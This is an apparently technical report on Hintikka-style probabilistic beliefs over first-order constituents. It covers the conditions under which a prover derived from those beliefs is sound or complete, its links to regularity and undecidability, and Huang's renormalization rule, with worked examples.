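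The agent described here is certain of every propositional tautology from the start, which is unrealistic for a person or a computer. The truth table of a formula with 100 distinct atomic sentences has 2^100 rows, and checking a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

Computing the beliefs is also infeasible in general. The normal form of (∀x)(∃m) m < x, a sentence with one predicate and two quantifiers, has far more members than the observable universe has atoms. We could compute the belief in this sentence under equal division only because the weights followed a simple pattern. Without a pattern, the agent would have to add up the weights one at a time.

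Galema (2025), in *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence*, recalls an objection by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi to all models with impossible worlds, which is that an agent can still be omniscient with respect to a weaker, non-standard logic. This is true of Hintikka trees, where the agent is certain of every sentence that is true in all the constituents to which it gives weight. But any systematic way of assigning beliefs will obey some logic, so Vardi's objection is most serious when the weaker logic is itself too hard to use, as it is here.

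Hintikka's theory of information met a similar objection, which he called the scandal of deduction. If a conclusion is true wherever the premises are true, it is hard to see how anyone learns anything by deducing it. He answered that the surface information of a sentence depends on the weights of the constituents that are not trivially inconsistent at a given depth. A deduction is informative when moving to a greater depth shows that some of those constituents are inconsistent, so their weight shifts to other constituents.

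Sequoiah-Grayson (2008) reconstructs this theory in detail in *The Scandal of Deduction* but rejects it, mainly because it covers too few deductions. The theory applies only to some deductions with relations such as <, and it counts every deduction in propositional logic or the logic of one-place predicates as uninformative. With the predicates "red" and "round", for example, all 16 kinds of world are possible, so going deeper rules none of them out.

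A defender could accept certainty about tautologies as a harmless idealization, because Huang's aim of guiding a proof search does not require a general measure of information, and because quantifiers are what make validity undecidable. Hintikka's own defence was similar. *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction* reports that he held theorems about relations to be informative because their logic is undecidable. The weakness of this defence is that a decidable problem can still be far too hard to solve in practice.

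### Counting the case splits

In *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi argue that the traditional view of deduction as uninformative clashes with the undecidability of first-order logic and the likely intractability of propositional logic. They therefore measure how much a reasoner has to suppose beyond the information it holds.

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque shows the difference. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) reports that more than 80% of people get this wrong, most of them by answering that it cannot be determined. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. The premises don't determine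 whether Anne is married, so we have to suppose each alternative in turn to find the answer.

Depth-bounded logics limit how many of these case splits a reasoner may nest inside each other. This report calls that limit the "level", to avoid confusion with quantifier depth. At level 0 there are no case splits. The reasoner may infer p from "p and q", or q from "p or q" and "not p", but no sentence follows without premises, not even "p or not p", so level 0 has no tautologies. A conclusion follows at level k if, for some part β of the premises or conclusion, it follows at level k − 1 both when β is added to the premises and when "not β" is added instead. Each level includes the one below, and together the levels recover all of classical propositional logic.

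For any fixed level, a program can check whether a conclusion follows in time polynomial in the length of the sentences. D'Agostino and Floridi show that at level 0 this time grows with the square of the length.

Peirce's law, "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p", follows at level 1 because splitting on p alone is enough to prove it. If p is true, the law is true because its consequent is p. If p is false, "if p then q" is true, so "if (if p then q) then p" is false, and the law is true because its antecedent is false. Pettigrew's student can therefore begin at level 0 without accepting the law and come to accept it at level 1.

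Baldi and Hosni add degrees of belief by starting the agent with weights on the information it holds. Each case split divides the weight of one description between two finer ones. At each level, the belief in a sentence is the total weight of the descriptions from which it follows by level-0 reasoning, excluding any that are already contradictory at level 0. With no other information, belief in Peirce's law is 0 at level 0. At level 1, it becomes 1 if the agent splits on p but stays at 0 if the agent splits on q. Belief in the law's negation is also 0 at level 0, so a belief of 0 here means a lack of support, and B(¬φ) = 1 − B(φ) no longer holds.

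This lets the agent express ignorance without dividing its belief evenly among the possibilities. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. At level 0, the belief in "yellow or green" is 2/3, while the beliefs in "yellow" and "green" are both 0. The agent has to divide the 2/3 only after a case split, and even then it need not divide it equally.

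Baldi and Hosni prove that every probability function on a propositional language is the limit of beliefs of this kind. They also show that, at a fixed level and with restrictions on the splits, an agent can efficiently check whether such beliefs can meet given numerical constraints. The corresponding problem for ordinary probabilities is NP-complete, and no efficient method is known for any NP-complete problem. The computation needed still grows steeply with the level. If the given sentences have s parts in total, the proof allows for up to s^(2^k − 1) ways of choosing the splits at level k. With 50 parts, that is 50 at level 1, 125,000 at level 2 and nearly 800 billion at level 3.

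The theory has two gaps as a replacement for Hintikka trees. It covers only propositional logic, so it does not represent doubts about quantifiers. It also excludes descriptions whose contradictions level-0 reasoning cannot detect, the propositional counterparts of B and C. Baldi and Hosni acknowledge that in such cases the agent would have to move weight from the refuted descriptions to the others, but they omit this for simplicity.

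Work on the first gap has begun. In *A depth-bounded approach to classical first-order logic*, D'Agostino and Larese (2023) discuss difficulties in Hintikka's account of how proofs introduce new individuals. In *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic*, D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) outline a hierarchy of approximations for sentences with quantifiers, and rules of proof for it. These theories describe which sentences follow from which. A probabilistic version would still need a rule for handling the weight on descriptions that turn out to be contradictory. One candidate is Huang's renormalization, which sets the weight of a refuted constituent to 0 and rescales the weights of the nearest surviving ones.

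## When does a prover built from beliefs never endorse a falsehood?

Huang turns degrees of belief into a prover by demanding certainty. The derived prover endorses a sentence φ exactly when the agent's belief in it is 1:

prove(φ) = ⊤ if B(φ) = 1, and ⊥ otherwise.

Here ⊥ means only that the prover does not endorse the sentence, not that the sentence is false. The prover refutes φ by endorsing ¬φ, which happens when B(φ) = 0. If B(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1, the prover endorses neither φ nor ¬φ. This is correct for (∀x)(∃m) m < x, since neither that sentence nor its negation is valid.

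The prover can never endorse both a sentence and its negation, because B(φ) and B(¬φ) add up to 1, but it can still endorse a falsehood. Suppose an agent puts all its depth-2 weight on U, the constituent in which every individual has something above it and nothing below it. The prover then endorses U, which is true in no structure. Soundness therefore requires some condition on the weights.

### The soundness theorem

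The condition is full support, which means that every satisfiable constituent has positive weight. If a Hintikka tree has full support, its derived prover is sound. The proof takes an arbitrary sentence φ that is not valid and shows that the prover does not endorse it:

1. Since φ is not valid, it is false in some structure M.
2. Let d be the depth of φ. Exactly one constituent of depth d is true in M. Call it δ.
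3. δ is not in the normal form of φ. The sentence φ is equivalent to the disjunction of the constituents in its normal form, so if δ were one of them, φ would be true in M.
4. δ is satisfiable, because it is true in M. By full support, H(δ) > 0.
5. The weights at depth d add up to 1, so B(φ) ≤ 1 − H(δ) < 1, and the prover withholds its endorsement.

For (∀x)(∃m) m < x, we can take M to be the natural numbers. Any positive weight on their constituent stops the prover from endorsing the sentence. The proof assumes nothing about the weights on unsatisfiable constituents, so an agent can be ignorant of a lot of logic and still have a sound prover.

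Huang's printed proof covers only part of the theorem. It assumes that the prover endorses an unsatisfiable sentence and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't rule out endorsing sentences that are satisfiable but not valid, such as (∀x)(∃m) m < x. The proof is easy to repair because its next step, that some satisfiable constituent lies outside the sentence's normal form, holds for every sentence that is not valid.

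The same mistake affects Huang's claim that a logically omniscient agent has belief 0 in every sentence that is not valid. Such an agent only has to give belief 0 to unsatisfiable sentences. For example, it could believe (∀x)(∃m) m < x to degree 0.6 and put the other 0.4 on the constituent of the natural numbers.

A computer running this prover would also have to add exactly. If an agent divides each constituent's weight equally among its refinements, the constituent of the natural numbers has a weight of about 2^−258, so the belief in its negation is about 1 − 2^−258. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds this to 1, so the program would endorse the negation, which is false of the natural numbers.

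### One zero in the wrong place

Full support is also necessary for soundness. Suppose some satisfiable constituent δ has weight 0. The normal form of ¬δ consists of all the other constituents of the same depth, so B(¬δ) = 1 and the prover endorses ¬δ. But δ is true in some structure, so ¬δ is not valid. The derived prover is therefore sound if and only if the tree has full support.

In the earlier example with four constituents, A, B, C and D have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only A and D are satisfiable. The agent believes "A or B or C" to degree 0.9, so the prover rightly does not endorse the sentence, which is false whenever D is true. If the agent moves D's 0.1 to A, the belief becomes 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, and the prover endorses a sentence that is not valid. This mistake comes from removing all of D's weight, not from giving weight to the impossible B and C. The agent could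 redistribute the weight on B and C freely, and the prover would stay sound as long as D kept some weight.

The prover makes the same mistake at every greater depth. Weights are never negative, so if D has weight 0, all its refinements do too. At least one refinement at each of these depths is satisfiable, and the prover also endorses its negation.

The prover's verdicts depend only on which constituents have weight 0. Two agents who give weight 0 to the same constituents therefore have the same derived prover, even if their positive weights differ greatly.

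### Reasonable beliefs

Checking for full support requires knowing which constituents are satisfiable. Huang therefore states the theorem for reasonable beliefs, which give positive weight to every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent. A satisfiable constituent is never trivially inconsistent, so reasonable beliefs have full support.

If the weights are exact fractions that a program can compute, the program can check this condition one depth at a time. At each depth, it lists the finitely many constituents, runs the test on each, and looks for any that pass but have weight 0. It can never finish checking every depth, but it will eventually find a violation if one exists.

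A program may never detect a violation of full support. When a constituent has weight 0, the program must check whether it is satisfiable, and the search through its refinements ends only if the constituent is unsatisfiable. An agent can avoid this problem by giving no constituent weight 0, for instance by dividing each constituent's weight equally among its refinements.

Reasonable beliefs must give positive weight to a constituent like U, which is unsatisfiable but passes the two-part test at depth 2, whereas full support allows it weight 0. An omniscient tree gives every unsatisfiable constituent weight 0, including U, so on the literal definition it is not reasonable, contrary to Huang's claim. A stronger test that caught U would not make the claim true, because every mechanical test misses some unsatisfiable constituent at that constituent's own depth.

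A prover can be sound even if the beliefs it is built from are not reasonable. Huang also remarks that such a prover will not be sound, because some consistent constituent will have zero weight, but this fails for the same reason. An agent with full support might look at depth 3, find that every refinement of U fails the test, and move U's weight to satisfiable constituents. Its beliefs would then no longer be reasonable in the literal sense, but its prover would still be sound.

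Huang's informal gloss is better than the formal definition. It calls an agent reasonable if the agent doesn't assign zero probability to any possibility it has been unable to falsify. An omniscient agent can falsify every unsatisfiable constituent, so the gloss lets it give them all probability 0. The soundness proof doesn't need the gloss either. Full support is enough, because the proof applies the positivity condition only to a satisfiable constituent.

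Omniscience alone does not guarantee full support. Suppose an agent puts all its weight on the constituents true of the integers. These are all satisfiable, so every unsatisfiable constituent has weight 0 and the tree is omniscient by definition. Yet its prover endorses every sentence true of the integers, including (∀x)(∃m) m < x.

### The principle of regularity

Full support is a version of regularity, a principle that Bayesians have debated since the 1950s. Regularity requires an agent to give positive probability to everything that is possible. The definition in Pettigrew's *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) deliberately leaves open whether "possible" means logically, metaphysically or conceptually possible. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek is especially interested in versions where what is possible depends on what the agent believes.

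If "possible" means "satisfiable", regularity for constituents is full support. Regularity then extends to sentences, because the normal form of a satisfiable sentence contains at least one satisfiable constituent, so the sentence gets positive belief. If "possible" means "not trivially inconsistent", regularity for constituents is Huang's condition of reasonable beliefs.

One defence of regularity uses bets. Hacking (2022), in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (first published in 1968), quotes Abner Shimony's definition, on which betting rates are strictly incoherent if someone can choose stakes so that the agent can at best break even and loses in at least one possible case. An agent that has moved D's weight to A has such rates. It regards $0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if D is true, so it will give the ticket away. It then loses $1 if D is true and gains nothing if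 D is false, whereas an ordinary Dutch book would make it lose in both cases.

Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna (2018), in *Strict coherence on many-valued events*, show that the link between such bets and regularity also holds in logics with more than two truth values. In these logics too, a probability assignment is strictly coherent if and only if it satisfies Rudolf Carnap's regularity condition.

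A different defence is about learning. As the philosopher Pruss (2021) points out, if a hypothesis H has probability 0 and the evidence E has positive probability, then

P(H | E) = P(H and E)/P(E) ≤ P(H)/P(E) = 0.

No such evidence can restore the hypothesis. The same is true in a Hintikka tree, because renormalization only rescales weights, and a weight of 0 stays 0. Once the agent has given D a weight of 0, refuting B and C won't restore it, and the prover will keep endorsing "A or B or C".

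A weight of 0 also ranks D equal to the contradiction "D and not D". *Fair infinite lotteries, qualitative probability, and regularity* (2022) defends the weak principle that one should never be at least as confident in something epistemically impossible as in something epistemically possible. This principle forbids the equal ranking when D is still epistemically possible for the agent. Some philosophers would assign 0 to possible and impossible things alike, then use conditional credences and relations between events to rank the possible ones higher. Thong (2023) gives a counterexample to three proposals of this kind. The derived prover uses only the total, so it cannot distinguish possible sentences of weight 0 from impossible ones.

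Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012) rebuts various defences of regularity and concludes that strict coherence is untenable. The best-known counterexamples involve infinitely many outcomes. Pruss's *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity* (2012) mentions an infinitely thin dart that hits a particular spot and a coin that lands heads on all of infinitely many tosses. Both outcomes are possible, yet each has probability 0 in standard probability theory.

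Some defenders of regularity give these outcomes an infinitesimal probability, which is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replies by considering the probability p that a fair coin tossed infinitely many times always lands heads. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2. The later tosses are also an infinite sequence of fair tosses, so they all land heads with probability p. So p = p/2, and only p = 0 satisfies this equation, even among infinitesimals. In *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, Easwaran also rejects this use of infinitesimals and attributes its popularity to two mistakes.

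Full support avoids these counterexamples because there are only finitely many constituents at each depth, so all of them can have ordinary positive weights that add up to 1. A case like the endless run of heads arises only along an infinite path through the tree. If each constituent on the path passes half its weight to the next, the weight at depth d is 2^−d, which is always positive, although the whole path has probability 0. Every sentence has a finite depth, so the prover never uses the probability of a whole path, and full support is enough to make it sound. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, argues that ordinary probability can handle the cases that come up in science if we choose a measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

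Conditioning on facts is harder to reconcile with full support. An agent that learns it is dealing with the integers must set the constituent of the natural numbers to 0, although that constituent is satisfiable. Its prover then endorses (∀x)(∃m) m < x, which isn't valid. Similarly, if an agent with full support conditions on a finite set of axioms, its prover endorses only consequences of those axioms. This is often what a mathematician wants, but the prover no longer endorses only valid sentences. To judge validity, the agent has to keep a separate tree conditioned only on logic.

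Many critics object to regularity as a requirement of rationality. They may be right, and an agent that neglects D may not be irrational, but its prover will still make mistakes.

### What a sound verdict is worth

The derived prover gives only a verdict, without steps that show another mathematician why the sentence is valid, and mathematicians usually care about this. They accept proofs that are incomplete, very long or partly done by computer, but they generally refuse merely probabilistic ones. The philosopher Don Fallis sees no epistemic grounds for the difference. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) answers that acceptable proofs are transferable, meaning that other experts can verify the claim without relying on the word of whoever found the proof. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis accepts that mathematicians'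 shared goals matter but denies that transferability explains a complete rejection of probabilistic proofs.

A derived prover with full support never endorses a falsehood, whereas a probabilistic proof can be wrong. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (Hamami, 2020) counts the Miller–Rabin primality test among the reliable ways of settling a mathematical claim without deducing it. The test checks a number against randomly chosen bases, and a composite number has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round.

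But its verdict isn't transferable either, because anyone who receives it has to trust that the tree has full support. This is easy to accept if the tree has no zeros. Otherwise each zero needs a justification, which the weights don't provide. If the agent set a constituent to 0 on a hunch, any endorsement that depends on that zero is no more reliable than the hunch.

If the zeros come from the test for trivial inconsistency, the agent can record why each constituent failed. The records for all the constituents missing from a sentence's normal form would together prove the sentence. But even at depth 2, there can be more than 2^255 of these records. A mathematician would replace them with one argument that covers them all, which would be an ordinary proof.

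Someone who does trust the tree learns from an endorsement that a search through all derivations will eventually find a proof, but not how long the search will take.

Soundness is also easy to achieve. If an agent divides every weight equally among the refinements, no constituent has weight 0, so its prover endorses a sentence only if the sentence's normal form contains every constituent. The prover therefore endorses all tautologies and some sentences with quantifiers, such as "if something has something above it, then something has something above or below it". It endorses no other valid sentences, and some of the ones it misses are very easy.

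One of these is "if everything is less than itself, then everything has something above it". It is valid because anything less than itself has itself above it, yet the agent believes it only to degree about 0.750004. The sentence is true in every refinement of three of the four depth-1 constituents, which have a total weight of 3/4. In the remaining constituent, something exists and everything is less than itself. This constituent has 2^256 − 1 refinements, but the sentence is true in only 2^240 − 1 of them, because 16 of the 256 available kinds of individual have nothing above them.

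All the other refinements are trivially inconsistent, so the agent gives almost a quarter of its weight to descriptions that a mechanical test would reject. If the agent moved that weight to the refinements in which the sentence is true, its prover would endorse the sentence and still be sound.

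## Why does an agent that is not logically omniscient miss valid sentences?

An agent that divides its weight equally misses "if everything is less than itself, then everything has something above it", but it can correct this by moving weight off constituents that are impossible. If it could do the same for every unsatisfiable constituent at every depth, it would miss nothing. Huang proves that if a tree is omniscient, meaning that every unsatisfiable constituent has weight 0, its derived prover is complete:

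1. Let φ be a valid sentence of depth d. Its normal form contains every satisfiable constituent of depth d.
2. The weights at depth d add up to 1, and the unsatisfiable constituents contribute nothing to this total. The satisfiable ones therefore have a total weight of 1.
3. So B(φ) = 1, and the prover endorses φ.

Conversely, if some unsatisfiable constituent δ has positive weight, the prover misses the valid sentence ¬δ. This sentence is valid because no structure makes δ true. Its normal form consists of all the other constituents of that depth, so B(¬δ) = 1 − H(δ), which is less than 1, and the prover does not endorse it.

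In U, for example, every individual has something above it and nothing below it. An agent might give U a weight of 0.01 and divide the rest among satisfiable constituents. It would then believe the valid sentence "if some individual has something above it, then some individual has something below it" only to degree 0.99, so the prover would not endorse it.

A derived prover is sound exactly when the tree has full support, so it is both sound and complete exactly when all the satisfiable constituents, and only those, have positive weight. In the example with A, B, C and D, A and D must both have positive weight, and B and C must have none.

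Trees like this exist, because we can define one by giving the root weight 1 and dividing the weight of each satisfiable constituent equally among its satisfiable refinements. Every satisfiable constituent has at least one satisfiable refinement, because any structure that makes a constituent true also makes one of its refinements true. This definition gives no method for finding which refinements are satisfiable.

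### How much one impossible constituent costs

A disjunction of constituents of the same depth is valid if it includes all the satisfiable ones, whether or not it includes any unsatisfiable ones. But an agent that gives positive weight to an unsatisfiable constituent is certain only of disjunctions that include it. The prover therefore misses half of the valid disjunctions at that depth if one unsatisfiable constituent has positive weight, and all but one in 1,024 if ten do. In the example, "A or D", "A or B or D", "A or C or D" and "A or B or C or D" are all valid, but an agent that gives weight to B and C endorses only the last.

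Nelte showed that the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent, so an agent has many opportunities to miss valid lists in this way. These fractions don't measure how useful the prover is, though. Most of the lists are far too long for anyone to write down, and a prover could miss nearly all of them and still endorse the theorems that mathematicians care about.

If an unsatisfiable constituent has positive weight, so does at least one of its refinements at each greater depth. Because all refinements of an unsatisfiable constituent are unsatisfiable, the negation of that refinement is another valid sentence that the prover misses.

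### What an omniscient agent believes

An omniscient tree always gives equivalent sentences the same degree of belief, because their normal forms can differ only in constituents of weight 0. The same is true of the standard probability models discussed in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, which put a probability on the set of worlds an agent considers possible.

Huang's mistaken claim that an omniscient agent has belief 0 in every sentence that is not valid comes from assuming that the normal form of such a sentence contains only unsatisfiable constituents. This is true only if the sentence itself is unsatisfiable. If the tree is omniscient and also has full support, the correct statement is:

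- B(φ) = 1 if φ is valid.
- B(φ) = 0 if φ is unsatisfiable.
- B(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1 if φ is true in some structures and false in others.

An omniscient agent can therefore still be uncertain, but only about which of the satisfiable constituents is true.

### Completeness alone is cheap

An agent can have an omniscient tree without knowing much logic. Suppose it puts all its weight on "Nothing exists" at depth 1, and on that constituent's only refinement at each greater depth. These constituents are all true in the empty domain, so every unsatisfiable constituent has weight 0.

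The derived prover now endorses a sentence exactly when it is true in the empty domain. A program can check this by counting every "for some" claim as false and every "for every" claim as true. The prover is complete because every valid sentence passes, including the implication from a suitable finite set of axioms to any theorem that follows from them, however hard the theorem is to prove. But it is unsound because it also endorses invalid sentences, such as both "everything is less than itself" and "nothing is less than itself".

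This agent is a counterexample to Huang's claim that the beliefs from an omniscient tree are never computable, since all its weights are 0 or 1 and a program can compute them. Huang's proof uses the weights to test which constituents are satisfiable, but a weight of 0 shows that a constituent is unsatisfiable only if the tree has full support. The claim is true for omniscient trees with full support.

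The same thing happens with any infinite path of satisfiable constituents. If an agent puts all its weight on one path, each of its beliefs is 0 or 1, so for every sentence φ its prover endorses either φ or ¬φ. Any finite set of constituents on the path is satisfiable, because the deepest one is satisfiable and implies the others. By the compactness theorem, some structure therefore makes the whole path true. The prover endorses exactly the sentences that are true in that structure. Logicians call such a set a complete theory because it contains each sentence of the language or its negation.

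No derived prover can endorse more sentences than this, because none can endorse both a sentence and its negation. The agent achieves completeness by being certain of far too many sentences.

### Why no program can have both

An agent that is not logically omniscient has an incomplete prover by definition, because omniscience is certainty of every valid sentence and the prover endorses whatever the agent is certain of. This does not establish whether the agent could have done better, since it might fail to be omniscient merely because it never tried to rule anything out.

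A much stronger claim is that no agent whose beliefs a program can compute has a prover that is both sound and complete. When the weights are exact fractions, this follows from the undecidability of validity, as it did for probabilities in general. A program can compute the normal form of any sentence φ and add up the weights in it, so it can check whether B(φ) equals 1. If the prover were sound and complete, that check would decide validity, which is impossible.

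Church and Turing's result applies even to a language with < as its only predicate, because László Kalmár showed in 1936 that one two-place predicate is enough to make validity undecidable. Validity remains undecidable if we allow the empty domain, because a sentence φ is true in every non-empty structure exactly when "if something exists, then φ" is valid.

The premise that the weights are exact fractions is the easiest to question. An agent might give a constituent a weight of 1/√2, which no program can write out in full. But a program can produce a fraction as close to this number as we like, so the number is still computable in a weaker sense. If all the weights are computable in this sense, so is every belief, because a belief is a finite sum of weights.

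But the program no longer has a general way to confirm that a belief equals 1, although it can confirm that a belief is below 1 whenever that is true. If B(φ) is 0.999 and we ask for an approximation with an error of at most 0.0001, the program returns a fraction no greater than 0.9991, which shows that the belief is below 1. If B(φ) is exactly 1, every approximation is also consistent with a value slightly below 1.

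The impossibility still holds under this weakening. Suppose the prover is sound and complete, and run two searches side by side. One lists all derivations and stops if it finds a proof of φ. The other computes closer and closer approximations to B(φ) and stops if one shows that B(φ) is below 1. The first search stops if φ is valid, and the second stops if φ is not valid, because B(φ) is then below 1. One of them always stops, so together they would decide validity.

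The premise is no weaker if we require only that a program can approach each belief from below, through fractions that increase towards it without any guarantee of how close they are. Subtracting the program's fractions for ¬φ from 1 gives values that approach B(φ) from above. With bounds on both sides that close in on B(φ), the program can still compute it as accurately as we like.

Finitely many corrections don't help either. Suppose a sound agent with computable weights learns that a million constituents are unsatisfiable, sets their weights to 0 and moves that weight to other constituents. The new weights are still computable, so the argument applies to them too. If the agent has kept full support, some other unsatisfiable constituent still has positive weight.

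No single program can produce a correct table of the satisfiable constituents for every depth. A program could in principle contain the correct tables for any limited range of depths, such as all those up to 10, because each depth has only finitely many constituents.

If a program could compute just the number of satisfiable constituents at each depth, we could determine which ones are satisfiable. For a given depth, we could search for refutations of all the constituents at once, and every unsatisfiable one would eventually be refuted. Once the number of constituents left matched the computed number, all of them would have to be satisfiable. At depth 2 in the language of <, at most 2^256 constituents are satisfiable, so a number of at most 78 digits would be enough to identify them. In *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, Huang calls the function that gives these numbers the dimension of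 a theory, counting only constituents that are compatible with the theory's axioms, and states that the dimension of an undecidable theory is not computable. The printed proof only mentions that a way of deciding constituents would decide all sentences. The search described above supplies the missing step, from computing the dimension to deciding constituents, for any theory whose axioms a program can list.

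### Where a program can have both

If a program can decide which constituents are satisfiable, a computable agent can have a prover that is both sound and complete. The agent divides the weight of each satisfiable constituent equally among its satisfiable refinements.

In monadic predicate logic, every predicate applies to one individual at a time, and an algorithm can decide which constituents are satisfiable. Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that the valid sentences of this logic are decidable. With the predicates "red" and "round", all 16 constituents of depth 1 are satisfiable. Hintikka's definition gives 2^64 constituents at depth 2, about 18 quintillion, but only 16 of these are satisfiable. In a depth-2 constituent, each description of an individual x lists the kinds of second individual that exist. Since no predicate relates individuals to each other, this list must be the same for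 every x and must match the constituent's main inventory, which a program can check directly.

An agent can therefore give each of the 16 constituents of depth 1 a weight of 1/16, and pass that weight down to its only satisfiable refinement at each greater depth. Its prover endorses every valid sentence of this language and no others. The agent still has many intermediate beliefs, such as believing "something is red and round" to degree 1/2, because 8 of the 16 inventories include that kind of individual.

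A decidable problem can still be hard. With ten one-place predicates, there are 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of individual and 2^1024 constituents at depth 1, which is a 309-digit number.

Axioms can also make the problem decidable. With axioms, we judge the prover by whether it endorses exactly the sentences that follow from them, and the agent gives weight only to constituents compatible with them. Huang's example is the theory of dense linear orders without endpoints, in a language with equality. Its axioms, which the rational numbers satisfy, require < to put all individuals in a single line, with another individual between any two and no first or last.

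These axioms prove or refute every sentence in the language, so exactly one constituent at each depth is compatible with them. If two constituents of the same depth were compatible with the axioms, the axioms could neither prove nor refute either one. A program can find the right constituent at any depth by searching through derivations from the axioms until it proves one, and this search always finishes. The agent gives that constituent weight 1.

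As printed, Huang's density axiom is that if x is less than y, some z is greater than both. It should be that some z lies between them. The integers satisfy the printed version, so that version would leave more than one satisfiable constituent from depth 3 onwards. If we allow the empty domain, we also need an axiom that something exists, because the other axioms all begin with "for every" and so hold there.

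This agent puts all its weight on a single path. As a prover of logical truths, it is unsound because it endorses "between any two individuals there is another", which is false of the integers. As a prover of what follows from the axioms, it is both sound and complete, because the axioms rule out every structure in which a sentence it endorses is false.

A theory doesn't have to settle every question for a computable agent to endorse exactly its consequences. The axioms for groups, which describe an operation that behaves like addition or like the composition of symmetries, leave many constituents satisfiable at greater depths. Huang contrasts them with dense orders because the theory of groups is undecidable, so no computable agent can endorse exactly its consequences. Adding the axiom that the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter makes the theory decidable, as Wanda Szmielew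 proved. The new theory still leaves many questions open, so a computable agent can be certain of everything that follows from its axioms and still be uncertain about, for example, whether the group has more than one element.

### Gödel's theorems and ordinary proof search

The missed sentences are a different matter from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern sentences that a particular theory can't prove. By the first theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's form, every consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has some sentence G that it can neither prove nor refute. By the second theorem, a somewhat stronger theory of this kind can't prove a sentence that expresses its own consistency.

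An incomplete prover fails to endorse some valid sentences, whereas a theory that is incomplete in Gödel's sense neither proves nor refutes some sentences. If such a theory has finitely many axioms, a prover is right not to endorse the implication from them to the Gödel sentence G or the implication to its negation, because neither is valid. Every sentence that a derived prover misses is valid, and so has a proof by the standard rules, by Gödel's earlier completeness theorem. The prover misses the sentence because of the agent's beliefs, not because the axioms are too weak.

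The two kinds of incompleteness are related through undecidability. If an agent put all its weight on one path of satisfiable constituents compatible with Robinson arithmetic, and a program could compute that path, the program would decide a complete, consistent theory that includes Robinson arithmetic. Gödel and Rosser showed that no program can do this. So a program cannot follow the path of the natural numbers with addition and multiplication, although it can follow the path of the empty domain or of the rational numbers in their usual order.

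A program that lists all derivations eventually accepts every valid sentence and no others. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the program never has to reject a sentence and runs forever when given one that is not valid. A derived prover with exact fractions as weights must accept or reject every sentence in finite time, and its answer can't change unless the agent's beliefs do.

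When the weights can only be approximated, though to any desired accuracy, the asymmetry reverses. A program can confirm that the prover does not endorse a sentence, but has no general way to confirm that it does. If an agent's prover is sound and its beliefs are fixed and computable, the agent will always doubt some valid sentences that the search eventually proves.

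## Does further reasoning recover the missed sentences?

An agent with computable beliefs and a sound prover always misses some valid sentences, but only if its beliefs stay fixed. If it keeps reasoning, then at each greater depth the test for trivial inconsistency catches impossibilities that passed before, and the agent can stop giving them weight. It must then redistribute that weight, because the weights at each depth must add up to 1. Hintikka described a way to do this in one paragraph in 1970, and Huang turned it into a precise rule called renormalization.

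### Moving the weight of a refuted constituent

Suppose the agent refutes a constituent R of depth d. The rule has four steps:

1. Go up the tree from R to the nearest ancestor that still has a refinement of depth d, other than R, with positive weight. Call this ancestor ρ.
2. Set R and all its refinements to 0, along with any constituents between ρ and R.
3. Multiply the weight of every other constituent below ρ by Z/Z⁺. Here Z is the total weight of ρ's children, and Z⁺ is the total weight of those children that step 2 did not set to 0.
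4. Leave ρ and the rest of the tree unchanged.

The branch that disappears in step 2 carried no weight except R's. So Z = H(ρ) and Z⁺ = H(ρ) − H(R), and the new weight of a surviving constituent δ below ρ is

H′(δ) = H(δ) × H(ρ) / (H(ρ) − H(R)).

The rule is undefined if R has all the weight at its depth, because no suitable ancestor then exists. This can't happen if the agent has full support and refutes only unsatisfiable constituents, since some satisfiable constituent at that depth always has positive weight.

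Ordinary conditioning on "not R" would divide every surviving weight in the tree by 1 − H(R). Renormalization conditions only within ρ, as if ρ were the whole space of possibilities, so Huang calls it a local Bayesian update. In *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, Huang also compares plausibility to energy, which a process can move but never create or destroy.

### A valid sentence can lose belief

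In the example with A, B, C and D, suppose all four refine the same constituent, which therefore has weight 1. Only A and D are satisfiable, so "A or B or D" is valid. The agent refutes B first and then C.

| | A | B | C | D | Belief in "A or B or D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| After refuting B | 0.571 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.714 |
| After refuting C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

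The first refutation multiplies the surviving weights by 1/0.7, and the second multiplies them by 1/0.714. Both steps are correct reasoning, but the first lowers the agent's belief in a valid sentence because, as far as the agent knew, B was one of the ways the sentence could be true. If the agent had refuted C first, its belief would have risen to 1 immediately.

This also happens with actual constituents. Suppose the language's only predicate is <, and an agent starts by dividing each constituent's weight equally among its refinements. "Something exists, and nothing is less than itself" has weight 1/4, spread over 2^256 − 1 refinements of depth 2. Only 255 of these pass the two-part test. Each x must be among its own ys, and no y can be less than itself, so a kind of individual x is determined by whether some y is above x but not below it, whether some y is below x but not above it, and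 whether some y is both. That gives 2^3 = 8 possible kinds, and so 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of kinds.

Once the agent has refuted the others, each of the 255 has a weight of 1/1020. One of them is U, the impossible constituent in which every individual has something above it and nothing below it. Its weight has risen from about 2^−258 to about 0.001.

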